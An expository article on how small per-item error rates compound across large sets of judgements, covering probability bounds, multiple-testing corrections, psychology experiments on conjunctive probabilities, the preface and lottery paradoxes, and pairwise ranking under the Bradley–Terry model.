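# How errors on single items compound across large sets of judgements

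## How per-item errors add up across a set

A judge who is right about almost every item in a large set is often wrong about at least one. The judge may be a proofreader checking sentences, a laboratory test screening blood samples, an examiner marking scripts or a computer program answering questions. People want to rely on many of these judgements at once, but the chance that all of them are right can be far smaller than the chance that any given one is. Philosophers call one form of this problem the preface paradox, in which an author believes every claim in a book but still expects the book to contain a mistake.

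*Per-item accuracy* is the probability that a judge is right about one item drawn from the set, and the *per-item error rate* is one minus this. *Whole-set correctness* means that the judge gets every item right. A figure such as "99% accurate" nearly always refers to per-item accuracy, but readers easily mistake it for a claim about the whole set.

How much the difference matters depends on how the judgements are used. Someone who publishes a complete ranking and stands by each position in it needs every item to be right. Scattered errors do little harm to an average over the set. Someone who will act on a single item, such as the candidate the judge placed first, needs only that judgement to be right.

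### The product rule

Take two items and a judge with 99% accuracy. The judge gets the first item right in 99% of cases. If success on the first has no bearing on the second, the judge also gets the second right in 99% of those cases, which gives 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 for both. Each further item brings another factor of 0.99. For n items and a per-item error rate e, the probability of whole-set correctness is

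(1 − e)^n

This is the product rule. It holds for *independent errors*, meaning that being wrong on one item does not change the chance of being wrong on another. The table gives the probability that a judge gets the whole set right under this rule.

| Per-item accuracy | 10 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

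The same values recur along the diagonals because the result depends almost entirely on the product ne, the expected number of errors in the set. For small e, (1 − e)^n is close to exp(−ne). With one expected error, the chance of a clean set is 37%, whether the set has 100 items at 99% accuracy or 1,000 items at 99.9%. With ten expected errors, it is about 1 in 23,000. At 99% accuracy, the chance of a clean set drops below one half at 69 items.

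The same judge can look excellent by a standard that allows some errors. At 99% accuracy, it makes an average of 10 errors in a set of 1,000 items, and most sets contain between 4 and 16. If the user needs only 98% of the items to be right, the judge can make up to 20 errors, and it meets that standard more than 99.8% of the time.

Running the rule backwards gives the error rate that a target requires. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, derive such a threshold for tasks that a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, works through in N steps. If the allowed chance of failure is δ, the error rate among the steps that the system keeps must lie below

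1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N)

For a 95% chance of no error across 1,000 items, the error rate per item can be at most about 1 in 19,500. A judge who now errs once in a hundred items would have to reduce that rate nearly two-hundredfold. A simpler, slightly stricter condition is that the number of items, N, times the error rate should stay below δ, the acceptable chance of at least one error. For the same target, this gives a limit of 1 in 20,000.

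Since one error spoils the set, repairing errors takes far less work than starting again. A judge with 99% accuracy who redid all 1,000 items after every failure would need about 23,000 complete passes, on average, to get a clean one. If someone could identify the wrong items, the judge would have to redo about ten. Liu and colleagues analyse a procedure of this kind, in which the system checks each step before going on and retries a rejected step up to a fixed number of times.

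The check limits how accurate the procedure can be. Suppose that each attempt has a probability ρ of being rejected and a probability w of being wrong but passing. The share of wrong results among those that pass is then w/(1 − ρ), which does not depend on the number of retries. More retries only make the system less likely to run out of attempts. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a task has 100 steps with up to 12 attempts at each, the check rejects half of all attempts, and at most 1 in 5,000 accepted steps is wrong. The chance that the whole chain is right is then at least 95.6%.

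### When errors depend on one another

Multiplying the separate accuracies requires independence. The chain rule of probability is more general and works without it. Under this rule, the chance that all items are right equals the chance that the first is right, times the chance that the second is right given that the first was, times the chance that the third is right given that both earlier ones were, and so on. This is why Liu and colleagues can give their guarantee without assuming independent steps. They assume a minimum chance of success at each step, given that everything before it was correct, and multiply those minimums.

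Often nobody knows these conditional chances. Limits still follow from the per-item error rate alone. The whole set cannot be right unless the first item is, so whole-set correctness has a probability of at most 1 − e. In the other direction, the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances of error, which is ne. Together:

max(0, 1 − ne) ≤ probability that every item is right ≤ 1 − e

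A judge who is 99% accurate per item can have any chance from 0 to 99% of getting a set of 100 items all right, and the 37% from the product rule is one point in that range. The chance is 99% when the mistakes all fall in the same sets, as with an examiner who marks one batch in a hundred with the wrong answer key and every other batch perfectly. It is 0 when the mistakes are spread evenly across sets, as with a typist who makes exactly one mistake, at a random place, on every 100-word page.

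The range is much narrower when the expected number of errors is small. For 1,000 items and an error rate of 1 in 20,000, the limits are 95% and 99.995%, and the product rule gives 95.1%. An expected number of 0.05 errors therefore gives at least a 95% chance of a clean set, however the errors depend on one another. The expected number is *ne*, the number of items times the error rate, under any form of dependence.

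Actual mistakes probably cluster more often than they avoid each other, because a tired judge, an ambiguous instruction or a faulty instrument affects many items at once. *Correlated errors* of this sort can change the answer enormously. Consider a judge who handles 1,000 items a day. On nine days in ten the judge errs on 0.1% of items. On the tenth day the rate is 9.1%. The average error rate is

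0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01

so the per-item accuracy is 99%, as before. On a good day the chance of getting all 1,000 items right is 0.999^1000, or 37%. On a bad day it is practically zero. Over all days it is 0.9 × 0.37, or 33%, where the product rule with 99% accuracy gives 0.00004. The true chance is more than 7,000 times the one that the independence assumption yields.

In this example, the correlation between errors on two items from the same day is only about 0.07, which a researcher might well dismiss as negligible. The effect arises because an error is a strong sign of a bad day. Once the judge has made one mistake, the chance of a mistake on any other item that day rises from 1% to about 8%.

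Clustering does not help every user, though. The average is still ten errors a day, with one on a typical good day and 91 on a typical bad one. For a user who can accept up to 20 errors a day, the judge with independent errors is satisfactory on more than 99.8% of days, but the judge with good and bad days is satisfactory on only 90%. Correlation makes a fully correct set more likely but a mostly correct set less likely, so whether correlated errors are better or worse depends on the use. How much a language model's errors cluster within one long piece of work has to be measured.

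The product rule requires more than independence between each pair of errors. The chance of error on each item must stay the same whatever the results on the other items, and a table of correlations between pairs cannot establish this. Suppose two coin tosses determine a judge's errors. The judge errs on item one if the first coin lands heads, on item two if the second does, and on item three if the coins differ. Each error has a probability of one half, and any two of them are independent. Yet the judge gets all three items right with a probability of one quarter, while the product rule gives one eighth.

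### What a spot check can establish

A sample of the judge's work is fairly likely to contain no errors even when the error rate is too high for the purpose. If m independent checks find no errors, one can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/m, because at a rate of 3/m the probability of finding none would be about exp(−3), or 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

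A few hundred checks are enough for users who need most items to be right, since 300 checks without an error put the error rate below 1%. Showing that a whole set is likely to be correct takes far more. For a set of 1,000 items to have a 95% chance of containing no errors, the error rate must be about 1 in 20,000, and showing that by sampling takes about 60,000 checks without an error. A clean record on 1,000 items shows only that the rate is below 0.3%, and at a rate of 0.3% the next 1,000 items have a 5% chance of all being correct.

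Sampling from the set itself does not help either. If a set of 1,000 items contains exactly one error, a random sample of 100 includes it one time in ten. A 95% chance of finding it requires checking 950 items, which is almost as much work as checking them all.

The figure of 3/m also holds only if the checks are independent. Suppose a checker examines 1,000 items, all from one day's work by the judge with good and bad days. On a third of days the judge makes no errors, and the checker would then conclude that the error rate is below 0.3%, although the long-run rate is 1%. This conclusion should be wrong at most one time in twenty, but here it is wrong one time in three. Taking the 1,000 items from 1,000 different days would remove the problem, but it would take nearly three years.

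Reviewing every item does better, if the reviewer can see what the judge missed. Suppose a set of 1,000 items is judged at 99% accuracy and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors. The error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that the set has no errors rises from 0.00004 to 0.37. A second reviewer of the same quality raises that chance to 0.90, and a third to 0.99. These figures assume that each reviewer catches 90% of the errors the others missed, which may not be true of colleagues with the same training or language models that share errors.

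### No errors at all, or few among the findings

Statisticians met this problem when they began to run many significance tests on the same data. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real effect. In 20 independent tests with no real effect in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

One response is to control the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for each. With 1,000 tests, each must pass at a level of 1 in 20,000. The method adds the separate chances of error, as the lower limit above did, so it holds under any dependence between the tests. However, many real effects of modest size fail such a strict test.

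Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a different target in 1995, the *false discovery rate*. This is the expected share of false positives among the results a researcher declares positive, with the share counted as zero when no results are declared positive. Their procedure uses each test's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. The researcher chooses an acceptable rate q, orders the n p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q/n, and declares the first k results positive. With q at 5%, a researcher who reports 100 findings can expect about five or fewer to be false. Benjamini and Hochberg proved the guarantee for independent tests, and later work extended it to some forms of positive dependence.

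Five false findings may be intolerable to a medical regulator who will approve every treatment on a list, but a geneticist choosing which hundred genes to study further wastes only a little effort on them.

The false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged items that are actually sound, also differs from the per-item error rate. Suppose that 10 items in a set of 1,000 are faulty, and that a judge correctly classifies 99% of the faulty items and 99% of the sound ones. The judge flags nearly all of the 10 faulty items and also about 10 of the 990 sound ones. About half of the flagged items are therefore sound, even though the judge is 99% accurate over the whole set. Per-item accuracy is a poor guide for anyone who acts only on the flagged items, especially when what they are looking for is rare.

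### How people estimate these chances

Experiments on *conjunctive events*, which occur only if all of several events occur, suggest that most people have a poor intuition for the product rule and correct too little for the number of events. Readers given only a per-item accuracy may therefore overestimate the chance that a large set contains no errors.

In the best-known experiment, Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between bets. A significant majority preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red, which wins 48% of the time (0.9^7), to a bet on a single draw from a bag that was half red, which wins 50% of the time. Most people also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which wins 52% of the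 time. Bar-Hillel concluded that people pull their estimate for a compound event towards the probability of its components. The bets in each pair differ by only two percentage points, so the choices show the direction of the mistake but little about its size.

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured how much people overestimate the chance that two events both happen. Twenty-nine students at the University of Basel learned the contents of five boxes of marbles by watching samples on a screen. They then estimated the chance of drawing a given kind of marble from one box, or given kinds from two boxes at once, and more accurate answers raised their chance of a bonus. On average, their estimates were too high by 0.03 for single boxes and by 0.18 for pairs. After a second round of experience, the students ordered the pairs more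 accurately, with the correlation between estimated and true probabilities rising from 0.41 to 0.62, but the average overestimate was still 0.17. In a second experiment, the overestimation shrank when memory aids kept the single-box probabilities in view.

The proposed explanation is that people average probabilities where they should multiply them. In the model that best fitted most participants, the estimate for a pair is a weighted average of the two probabilities, with more weight on the lower one. With a weight of 0.8 on the lower value, chances of 0.5 and 0.8 give an estimate of 0.56, whereas the product is 0.40. The experiment covered only pairs, but if people also average across larger sets, they would give the same estimate for a hundred items at 0.99 each as for one, because the average is 0.99 under any weighting.

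People can misjudge combined probabilities even when they are given all the numbers. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) described a game to 82 psychology undergraduates. A single player had to draw a chip of a given colour from a bag, while both members of a two-person team had to do the same from their own bags. One team member always had the same odds as the single player, so the team could never be the likelier winner. When the single player's chance was 75% and the second team member's was 25%, 19.5% of the students still rated the team more likely to win. When those chances were reversed, 59.8% did. One likely draw seems to have made the combination look likely. In a later study of 76 adults in the same paper, thinking aloud did not reduce errors on this task.

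The evidence is less clear for the opposite event, that at least one of many things happens, which is what a person would be asking about if they wanted to know whether a large set contains an error. Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, asked 300 adults to choose between two games. In one, the player draws 20 times, with replacement, from a jar with one red marble among 20, and has a 64% chance of drawing the red marble at least once and winning. The other was a single draw with a 60%, 65% or 70% chance of winning, depending on the group. Of the 300 participants, 217 chose the single draw, and the preference was just as strong in the 60% group, for which it was the worse bet. Other participants estimated the chance of drawing the red marble at least once at about 42%. For 300 draws from a jar of 300 marbles, they estimated it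 at about 38%, when the true chance is 63%.

This agrees with Bar-Hillel's result for "at least one" events. Yousif and Keil then kept the same odds but changed the story to one in which a player presses a button 100 times, with a 1 in 100 chance of a prize each time. This time, 71 of 100 people preferred the 100 presses to a single press with a 65% chance of winning, although 100 presses yield at least one prize only 63% of the time. When people divided 100% among no prize, one prize and more than one, they gave "no prize" an average of 25% in the button story and 62% in the marble story. The correct figure is about 36% in both. Yousif and Keil suggest that people imagine the prizes as a limited stock that must come out sooner or later, unless the story makes it clear that earlier trials don't affect later ones, as returning the marble does.

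The result is a problem for the usual explanation of Bar-Hillel's findings. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed them to anchoring, in which people start from the probability of a single event and adjust it too little. Anchoring on 1 in 100 should also make the estimate too low in the button story, but it was too high. Yousif and Keil did not retest the bets in which every draw must succeed, so their experiments cast doubt on anchoring as the cause of the overestimation of conjunctions, but not on the overestimation itself.

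Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, reviewed the methods of 604 experiments, including some on compound events. Most research on judgement since 1974 has given people written descriptions and little chance to learn. Of the older experiments they examined, which had led to a more favourable view of human statistical intuition, 56% gave feedback, and the typical participant made dozens of responses. No experiment in Tversky and Kahneman's founding papers gave feedback. Lejarraga and Hertwig argue that findings from one kind of experiment may not apply to the other. This caution applies fully to the chip game and the imagined jars and buttons, but less to the Basel experiment, whose participants learned the probabilities from repeated samples and still overestimated the combinations. A person who checks items for a living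 and hears about every mistake may do better than any of these participants.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

So far each item has had the same chance of error. That is a poor description of *pairwise comparisons*, in which the judge decides which of two items is better or ranks higher. It is easy to tell a very good essay from a very bad one and hard to separate two good ones. The most widely used description of this is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a score s, and the chance that item A wins a comparison with item B depends only on the difference between their scores:

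P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of about 4.6 gives 99%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these percentages, so the scores have no natural zero.

Suppose three items A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. A judge who follows the model has a 73% chance of preferring A to B, a 73% chance of preferring B to C, and an 88% chance of preferring A to C. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three comparisons agree with the scores is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88, or 47%. There is also a 13% chance that the results form a *cycle*, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which fits no ranking of the three.

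## A book whose author believes every claim in it

Authors of long books often thank their colleagues in the preface and add that any remaining mistakes are their own. Some admit that mistakes do remain. In a 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics, R. L. Wilder wrote of "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein". The philosopher David Makinson read that sentence as a graduate student and built a puzzle on it. In *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), he argued that such an author holds beliefs that cannot all be true, yet seems reasonable. The argument has four steps.

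1. The book makes claims s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The author has good grounds for each of them and believes it.
2. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, among claims the author had also believed. The author therefore has good grounds to believe that at least one claim in the new book is false.
3. If at least one claim is false, then the single long statement "s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ" is false.
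4. The n claims and the denial of that long statement cannot all be true. The author holds n + 1 beliefs that are jointly inconsistent, and knows it.

The puzzle also arises outside books. Makinson notes that it would seem rash for a philosopher to declare "All my present philosophical views are correct," and merely honest to expect some of them to be wrong.

If a book has 1,000 claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the product rule gives a 63% chance that the book contains a mistake. Dependence between errors could make that chance much higher or lower. The author's record is better evidence than this calculation because it shows how often whole books contained mistakes, which already reflects any dependence.

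The author is much less confident that the book contains a mistake (63%) than that any single claim in it is true (99.9%). The book would need 6,905 claims, with independent errors, for the author to be equally confident of both. Makinson's note contains no probabilities, but the difference between 63% and 99.9% matters for some of the answers below.

David Hume had made a related point in "Of scepticism with regard to reason", a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He observed that merchants with long accounts rely on the way the accounts are laid out as well as on the accountant's skill, because the assurance that skill gives varies with the accountant's experience and the length of the account. He then argued that any long sum consists of additions of two numbers. If any one of these additions were certain, all of them would be, and so would the total. Nobody is certain of the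 total of a long account, so no single addition is quite certain either. The step from certain parts to a certain total is sound, because if each of 1,000 claims has a probability of 1, so does the claim that they are all true. If each claim has any lower probability, doubt can build up.

### Three principles and a lottery

The paradox depends on three principles about rational belief, each of which looks harmless.

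- The *Lockean thesis*, which philosophers name after John Locke: it is rational to believe a claim if and only if it is rational to give it a probability above some threshold, close to 1 but below it.
- *Conjunctive closure*: if it is rational to believe A and rational to believe B, it is rational to believe "A and B". By repeating the step, one can join any finite number of beliefs.
- *Consistency*: it is never rational to hold beliefs that one can see cannot all be true.

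With a threshold of 99%, the author believes each of the book's 1,000 claims but not that they are all true, which has a probability of only 37%. The Lockean thesis therefore conflicts with closure. The author's beliefs are still consistent, because the probability that the book contains a mistake is 63%, too low for the author to believe it. With 4,603 claims, that probability also passes 99%, so the author believes every claim and also believes that the book contains a mistake, which is inconsistent. Hans Rott's *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* lists two separate drawbacks of a probability threshold: rational beliefs cannot always be combined, and they may contradict one another.

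The *lottery paradox*, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg first presented at a meeting in 1959, shows that a higher threshold does not help. For any threshold t below 1, imagine a fair lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets, exactly one of which will win. This means at least 101 tickets for a threshold of 99%, or 1,000,001 for 99.9999%. Each ticket's chance of losing is above t, so under the Lockean thesis it is rational to believe that it will lose. By closure, it is then rational to believe that no ticket will win. But it is also rational to believe that one will, so by closure it is rational to believe a contradiction.

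The expected number of false beliefs is one in both the lottery and the book, but the errors depend on each other in different ways. With a million tickets, exactly one of the million beliefs "this ticket will lose" is false, so they cannot all be true, whereas the book may contain no mistakes. Someone who learns that 999,999 tickets have lost knows that the last one has won, but a reader who confirms 999 claims in the book usually has, if anything, more reason to trust the last.

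Douven, in the essay collection *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, reports that very few philosophers would accept belief in an explicit contradiction, but that they are far from agreeing on which of the other two principles to give up or weaken. One proposal separates the lottery case from the book case. Dana Nelkin, in the same collection, argues that it is never rational to believe something solely because it has a high statistical probability. On this view, Nelkin's plans and flight receipt make it rational for Nelkin to believe that next month's trip to Munich will happen, but it is not rational to believe that a given lottery ticket will lose, even though that is more probable. Nelkin's reason is that statistics alone do not connect the belief with the fact that would make it true.

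Nelkin's principle that statistical evidence alone cannot make a belief rational solves the lottery paradox, because it is then not rational to believe of any particular ticket that it will lose. Its effect on the preface paradox is less clear. The author has archives and documents behind each claim in the book, so those beliefs are still rational. The belief that the book contains a mistake may rest only on the error rate of earlier books, and in that case the principle would allow the author to say only that a mistake is very likely. Many philosophers reject the principle because they think it is surely rational to believe something so probable, even if one does not know it.

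### Refusing to join beliefs

Kyburg's own solution was to give up closure. A person may believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will. Kyburg joked that people who insist on joining their beliefs suffer from "conjunctivitis". He also objected that people who believed only what is certain would have almost no beliefs about the world.

Makinson's first solution was more tentative. It treats each belief in the book, and the one in the preface, as rational, but not the whole collection. One consequence, which Makinson called "remarkable and perhaps unwelcome", is that an author who wants a rational set of beliefs must change some of them, though the note does not specify which.

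Richard Foley gave a reason for the author to keep believing every claim in the book. Ten cups stand on a table, and nine of them cover a pea. For each cup, a player guesses whether there is a pea under it, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong. Guessing "pea" every time guarantees one mistake and a profit of $8. A player who tries for a perfect score by guessing "no pea" for one cup makes $10 one time in ten and $6 otherwise, or $6.40 on average. The best available policy can therefore be one that guarantees an error, and the same may hold for someone who wants to believe many truths and few falsehoods.

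The most serious objection concerns arguments. Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, points out that a valid argument constrains what we can believe because we cannot consistently accept its premises and deny its conclusion. If a rational person may hold inconsistent beliefs, they may sometimes accept every premise and still deny the conclusion. Foley and others must then explain why this is allowed for a book of 1,000 claims but not for a proof with three premises. According to Douven, philosophers first responded to the lottery paradox by giving up closure, but most later thought this sacrificed too much and tried to replace the Lockean thesis instead.

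Nearly half a century later, Makinson returned to the problem in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (2012) and proposed two conditions for tolerating an inconsistency. The first is that even the smallest inconsistent group among the beliefs must be large. If the claims in the book are logically unrelated, the author can derive a contradiction only from all 1,000 claims together with the preface, and leaving out any one claim removes it. Someone who believes both that a battle took place in 1415 and that it did not fails this condition, because those two beliefs alone are contradictory. The second condition is that the inconsistency must be hard to remove.

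Makinson considers three ways for an author to deal with believing every claim in a book while also believing that the book contains mistakes. The author could stop believing that it contains mistakes, but that would ignore experience. The author could remove claims until a mistake became unlikely, but if each claim independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, only 51 of the 1,000 claims could stay for the book to have a 95% chance of containing no mistakes. Or the author could keep checking all the claims, which Makinson recommends until it takes too much time and effort. The author may then publish, assert each claim and admit in the preface that some are wrong, but may not assert that the whole book is right.

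### Counting how many beliefs one may join

James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens took up Foley's defence of the Lockean thesis in 1999 and made it quantitative. They start from what a person is willing to believe and work back to the threshold. Someone who believes that a given ticket will lose in a lottery of 1,000 tickets, but suspends judgement when there are only 100, has a threshold between 99% and 99.9%. The preface gives another limit. Suppose an author believes each of n claims, and also believes that at least one is false, all with a probability of at least t. The chance that at least one claim is false is then at most n(1 − t), the sum of the separate chances. For the preface to reach the threshold too, n(1 − t) must be at least t, which gives

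t ≤ n/(n + 1)

An author who believes 1,000 claims and the preface therefore has a threshold of at most 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. The threshold can be that high only if no two claims can be false together, as in a lottery with one winning ticket. If the errors are independent, the threshold can be at most about 99.47%, so the author in the earlier example, whose threshold is 99.9% and whose 1,000 claims just reach it, is not entitled to believe the preface without better evidence than the arithmetic.

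By the same reasoning, if k beliefs each have a probability of at least t, and k(1 − t) is less than 1, there is some chance that they are all true, so they cannot contradict one another. With a threshold of 99%, any 99 beliefs are sure to be consistent, while 100 may not be. With a threshold of 99.9%, any 999 are. This partly answers the complaint about arguments. A person with a high threshold can never rationally accept the premises of a short valid argument and also believe that its conclusion is false, but may do so when there are hundreds of premises.

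However, being consistent is a much weaker requirement than being believable. Ninety-nine beliefs at 99% each might have only a 1% chance of all being true. The author can believe the joined claim only if it also reaches the threshold. With claims at 99.9% and a threshold of 99%, ten claims are safe to join under any dependence, but an eleventh may take the total below 99%. A claim that only just reaches the threshold leaves no room for another uncertain one. The results also depend heavily on the threshold, which nobody can state exactly for their own beliefs. Makinson compares choosing a threshold to the ancient puzzle of how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, and concludes that any precise figure involves some convention.

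On this answer, the author may assert any ten claims together, but not all the book's claims together. Whether the author may also assert that the book contains a mistake depends on the book's length and on how the errors are related.

### Tying belief to certainty, context or stability

Philosophers who want to keep closure have to change the Lockean thesis. The simplest change is to set the threshold at 1, so that a person believes only what is certain. If each claim is certain, then their conjunction is certain too, and both paradoxes disappear. But an author who is 99.9% sure of each claim would then believe none of them.

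One could try to lessen this problem by allowing that people are rationally certain of many ordinary things. Kauss (2021), in *Context-sensitivity and the Preface Paradox for credence*, argues that the preface paradox then returns for degrees of confidence. If the author is rationally certain of each of 1,000 claims, the laws of probability require certainty that they are all true, but the author's past mistakes are still just as good a reason to doubt this. On the certainty view, the author either may assert that the whole book is right or must refrain from asserting some of its claims.

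Clarke instead ties belief to context, so that a person believes a claim if it is true in all the most plausible of the possibilities they take seriously at the time. In Clarke's example, a historian called Jennifer considers the various ways past events might have gone while she writes the body of her book, but not whether historians in general make mistakes. When she writes the preface, she considers that too, so she takes more possibilities seriously. She now believes that some claim in the book is wrong, and she believes of each claim only that it is very likely, so she never holds all the conflicting beliefs at once.

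The account preserves consistency among the premises of an argument, because people consider those premises together, in one context. It also explains why a heckler would sound absurd if they accused Jennifer of arrogance for having "effectively claimed" to be free of error. She could answer that she had taken no view on whether she had made any errors.

Jennifer might still seem obliged to hold the inconsistent beliefs if she considered all her evidence at once, both for each claim and about her own tendency to make mistakes. Clarke replies that no human being can keep a whole book in mind like this, and that an ideal thinker who could should believe only that each claim is probably true. In his example, one expert tells Jennifer that team A will not win a basketball match, another tells her that team B will not win, and she knows that draws almost never happen. She clearly ought not to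 believe both experts and also believe that one of the teams will win.

The match has only two claims, though, and evidence against one is evidence for the other. With 1,000 claims, a general doubt gives Jennifer hardly any reason to doubt a particular date or name. Yet on Clarke's account, she no longer believes any of the claims outright once someone raises that doubt. In the preface, she may assert that the book contains mistakes and that each claim in it is very likely to be true. While she isn't considering her own fallibility, she may combine claims freely, but she cannot use the resulting conjunction to answer a reader who asks whether the book contains a mistake.

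Hannes Leitgeb's *stability theory* starts from the observation that new information can easily lower some high probabilities. A belief is rational only if its probability is high and would stay high if the person learned anything that the belief leaves open. The theory preserves closure because all of a person's beliefs follow from one strongest belief, which must itself be stable in this way. Suppose the threshold for "high" is one half, the lowest value Leitgeb allows. If one learned that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 had won, the probability that ticket 1 will lose would fall from 99.9999% to 50%, which is not above the threshold. It is therefore not rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose.

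That verdict depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. If the only question is whether ticket 1 wins, and not which other ticket might, then only learning that ticket 1 has won could lower the probability that it loses. The belief that it will lose is then stable and rational. Douven describes this dependence on context as a drawback of the theory, but some such drawback may be unavoidable. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, also in Douven's collection, prove that under very minimal conditions the rationality of a belief cannot depend only on the probability of the claim believed.

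The book is a harder case because the author's strongest belief would have to include every claim the author believes and still have a probability above one half. If each of 1,000 claims is 99.9% likely to be true and errors are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 37%. At most 692 of the claims could together meet even this minimum, and the author would have no reason to drop one claim rather than another.

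Leitgeb argues that someone who publishes a great many statements asserts only that the vast majority are true, not that all of them are. The author can be confident of this weaker claim. If errors are independent, the chance that at least 995 of the 1,000 claims are true is 99.9%. If they are not, the expected number of errors is still one, so the chance of 100 or more errors is at most 1%, and the author can be at least 99% sure that more than 900 claims are true. The weakness of this answer is that readers rarely use a book as a whole. A reader who looks up the date of a treaty wants the author to stand behind that date, and asserting that the vast majority of the book's claims are true does not commit the author to any particular one.

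*Fallibilism, verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox* (Cevolani 2016) takes a related approach based on *verisimilitude*, or closeness to the truth. A long description that is accurate except for one detail is false but close to the truth. Cevolani argues that a rational person may accept such a statement even when it is probably false. On this view, the author may accept the whole book while thinking it false in some detail. Many philosophers would say that accepting something without taking it to be true is not belief.

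In *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, Lissia and Sprenger (2024) keep one half of the Lockean thesis, that a high probability is enough for rational belief, but drop the other, that every rational belief must have a high probability. They also restrict the rules for reasoning from one belief to another, because the lottery paradox shows that the half they keep leads to a contradiction when combined with unlimited closure.

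### Joining beliefs at a cost

Makinson's later proposal is to keep on joining beliefs but to keep track of what each step costs. It relies on a result that the logician Ernest Adams developed in the 1960s from work by George Boole. Call the *uncertainty* of a claim one minus its probability. In any valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

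u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ)

This holds, with or without independence, because a valid argument cannot have a false conclusion unless at least one premise is false. For two joined claims, Makinson also gives the exact loss:

u(A and B) = u(A) + u(B) − u(A or B)

The last term is the chance that both claims are false. If two claims each have a 99.9% chance of being true and can never be false together, the chance that both are true is 99.8%. If they are always true or false together, it stays at 99.9%.

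Makinson calls a rule of this kind *lossy*, by analogy with the compression of digital images. A sharp photograph can be compressed a few times without visible damage, but not indefinitely. Similarly, one may join beliefs that start well above the threshold, as long as one does not join too many. Ten premises that each have a probability of 99.9% give a conclusion with a probability of at least 99%, and fifty give at least 95%.

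Some tempting rules of inference have no limit on how much they can reduce a conclusion's probability. For example, adding a condition to a premise can reduce it to zero in one step, however high it was before. Even if almost every train on a line arrives on time, there may be no chance of a train doing so during a strike. By contrast, when two claims each have a probability above one half, the probability that both are true is always above zero.

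Makinson compares this with earlier attempts to preserve closure. In one, people treat every belief above the threshold as certain until they have reason to reject it. This saves effort, but if they always do it, they can still infer that no ticket will win. Another attempt calls a rule sound if making the premises probable enough can make the conclusion as probable as we like. Joining two beliefs passes this test because two premises that are each 99.5% probable are enough to make the conclusion at least 99% probable. But the required probability rises with the number of premises, so a rule that allows unlimited joining again leads to the lottery paradox. Adams's sum avoids this because it explicitly adds up the losses in probability.

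The rule is hard to apply because the author needs to know the uncertainties at least roughly, and few authors could say whether they are 99% or 99.9% sure of a claim. Those who can may wonder why they need the concept of belief at all, since they could use the probabilities directly. A reasonable reply is that people cannot reason with probabilities all the time, and that a belief well above the threshold is safe to use in a short argument without a calculation. The rule then serves as a warning that a long argument needs a calculation.

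If a book makes 1,000 claims and the author is 99.9% sure of each, the uncertainties add up to 1, so the sum doesn't rule out that the book is certain to contain a mistake. The author may still draw conclusions from a few dozen claims at a time, and may also say in the preface that there are mistakes. To assert with 95% confidence that the whole book is right, the author would have to reduce the total uncertainty to 0.05. The claims need not share it equally. If 950 of them are routine dates and names with an error rate of 1 in 100,000, they contribute only 0.0095, and the other 50 can each have an error rate of about 8 in 10,000. An author with limited time for checking should therefore spend most of it on the few claims most likely to be wrong.

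## Sorting a list by error-prone comparisons

A ranking of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 claims, one for each pair, so a ranking of 20 items contains 190 and a ranking of 1,000 contains 499,500. These claims are tightly linked, because anyone who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C.

Because of these links, a *complete ranking*, an order of all the items from first to last, is right as long as its n − 1 pairs of neighbours are in the right order. For 20 items, that means 19 pairs instead of all 190. But a judge gets these pairs wrong most often, because neighbours are the items that resemble each other most.

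### Twenty items, one unit apart

Suppose 20 items have Bradley–Terry scores of 20, 19, 18 and so on down to 1, so a judge's chance of picking the better of two items depends only on how many places apart they are. The judge compares every pair once, and the errors are independent.

| Places apart | Pairs | Accuracy | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 73.1% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 18 | 88.1% | 2.1 |
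| 3 | 17 | 95.3% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 98.2% | 0.3 |
| 5 or more | 120 | 99.9% | 0.2 |

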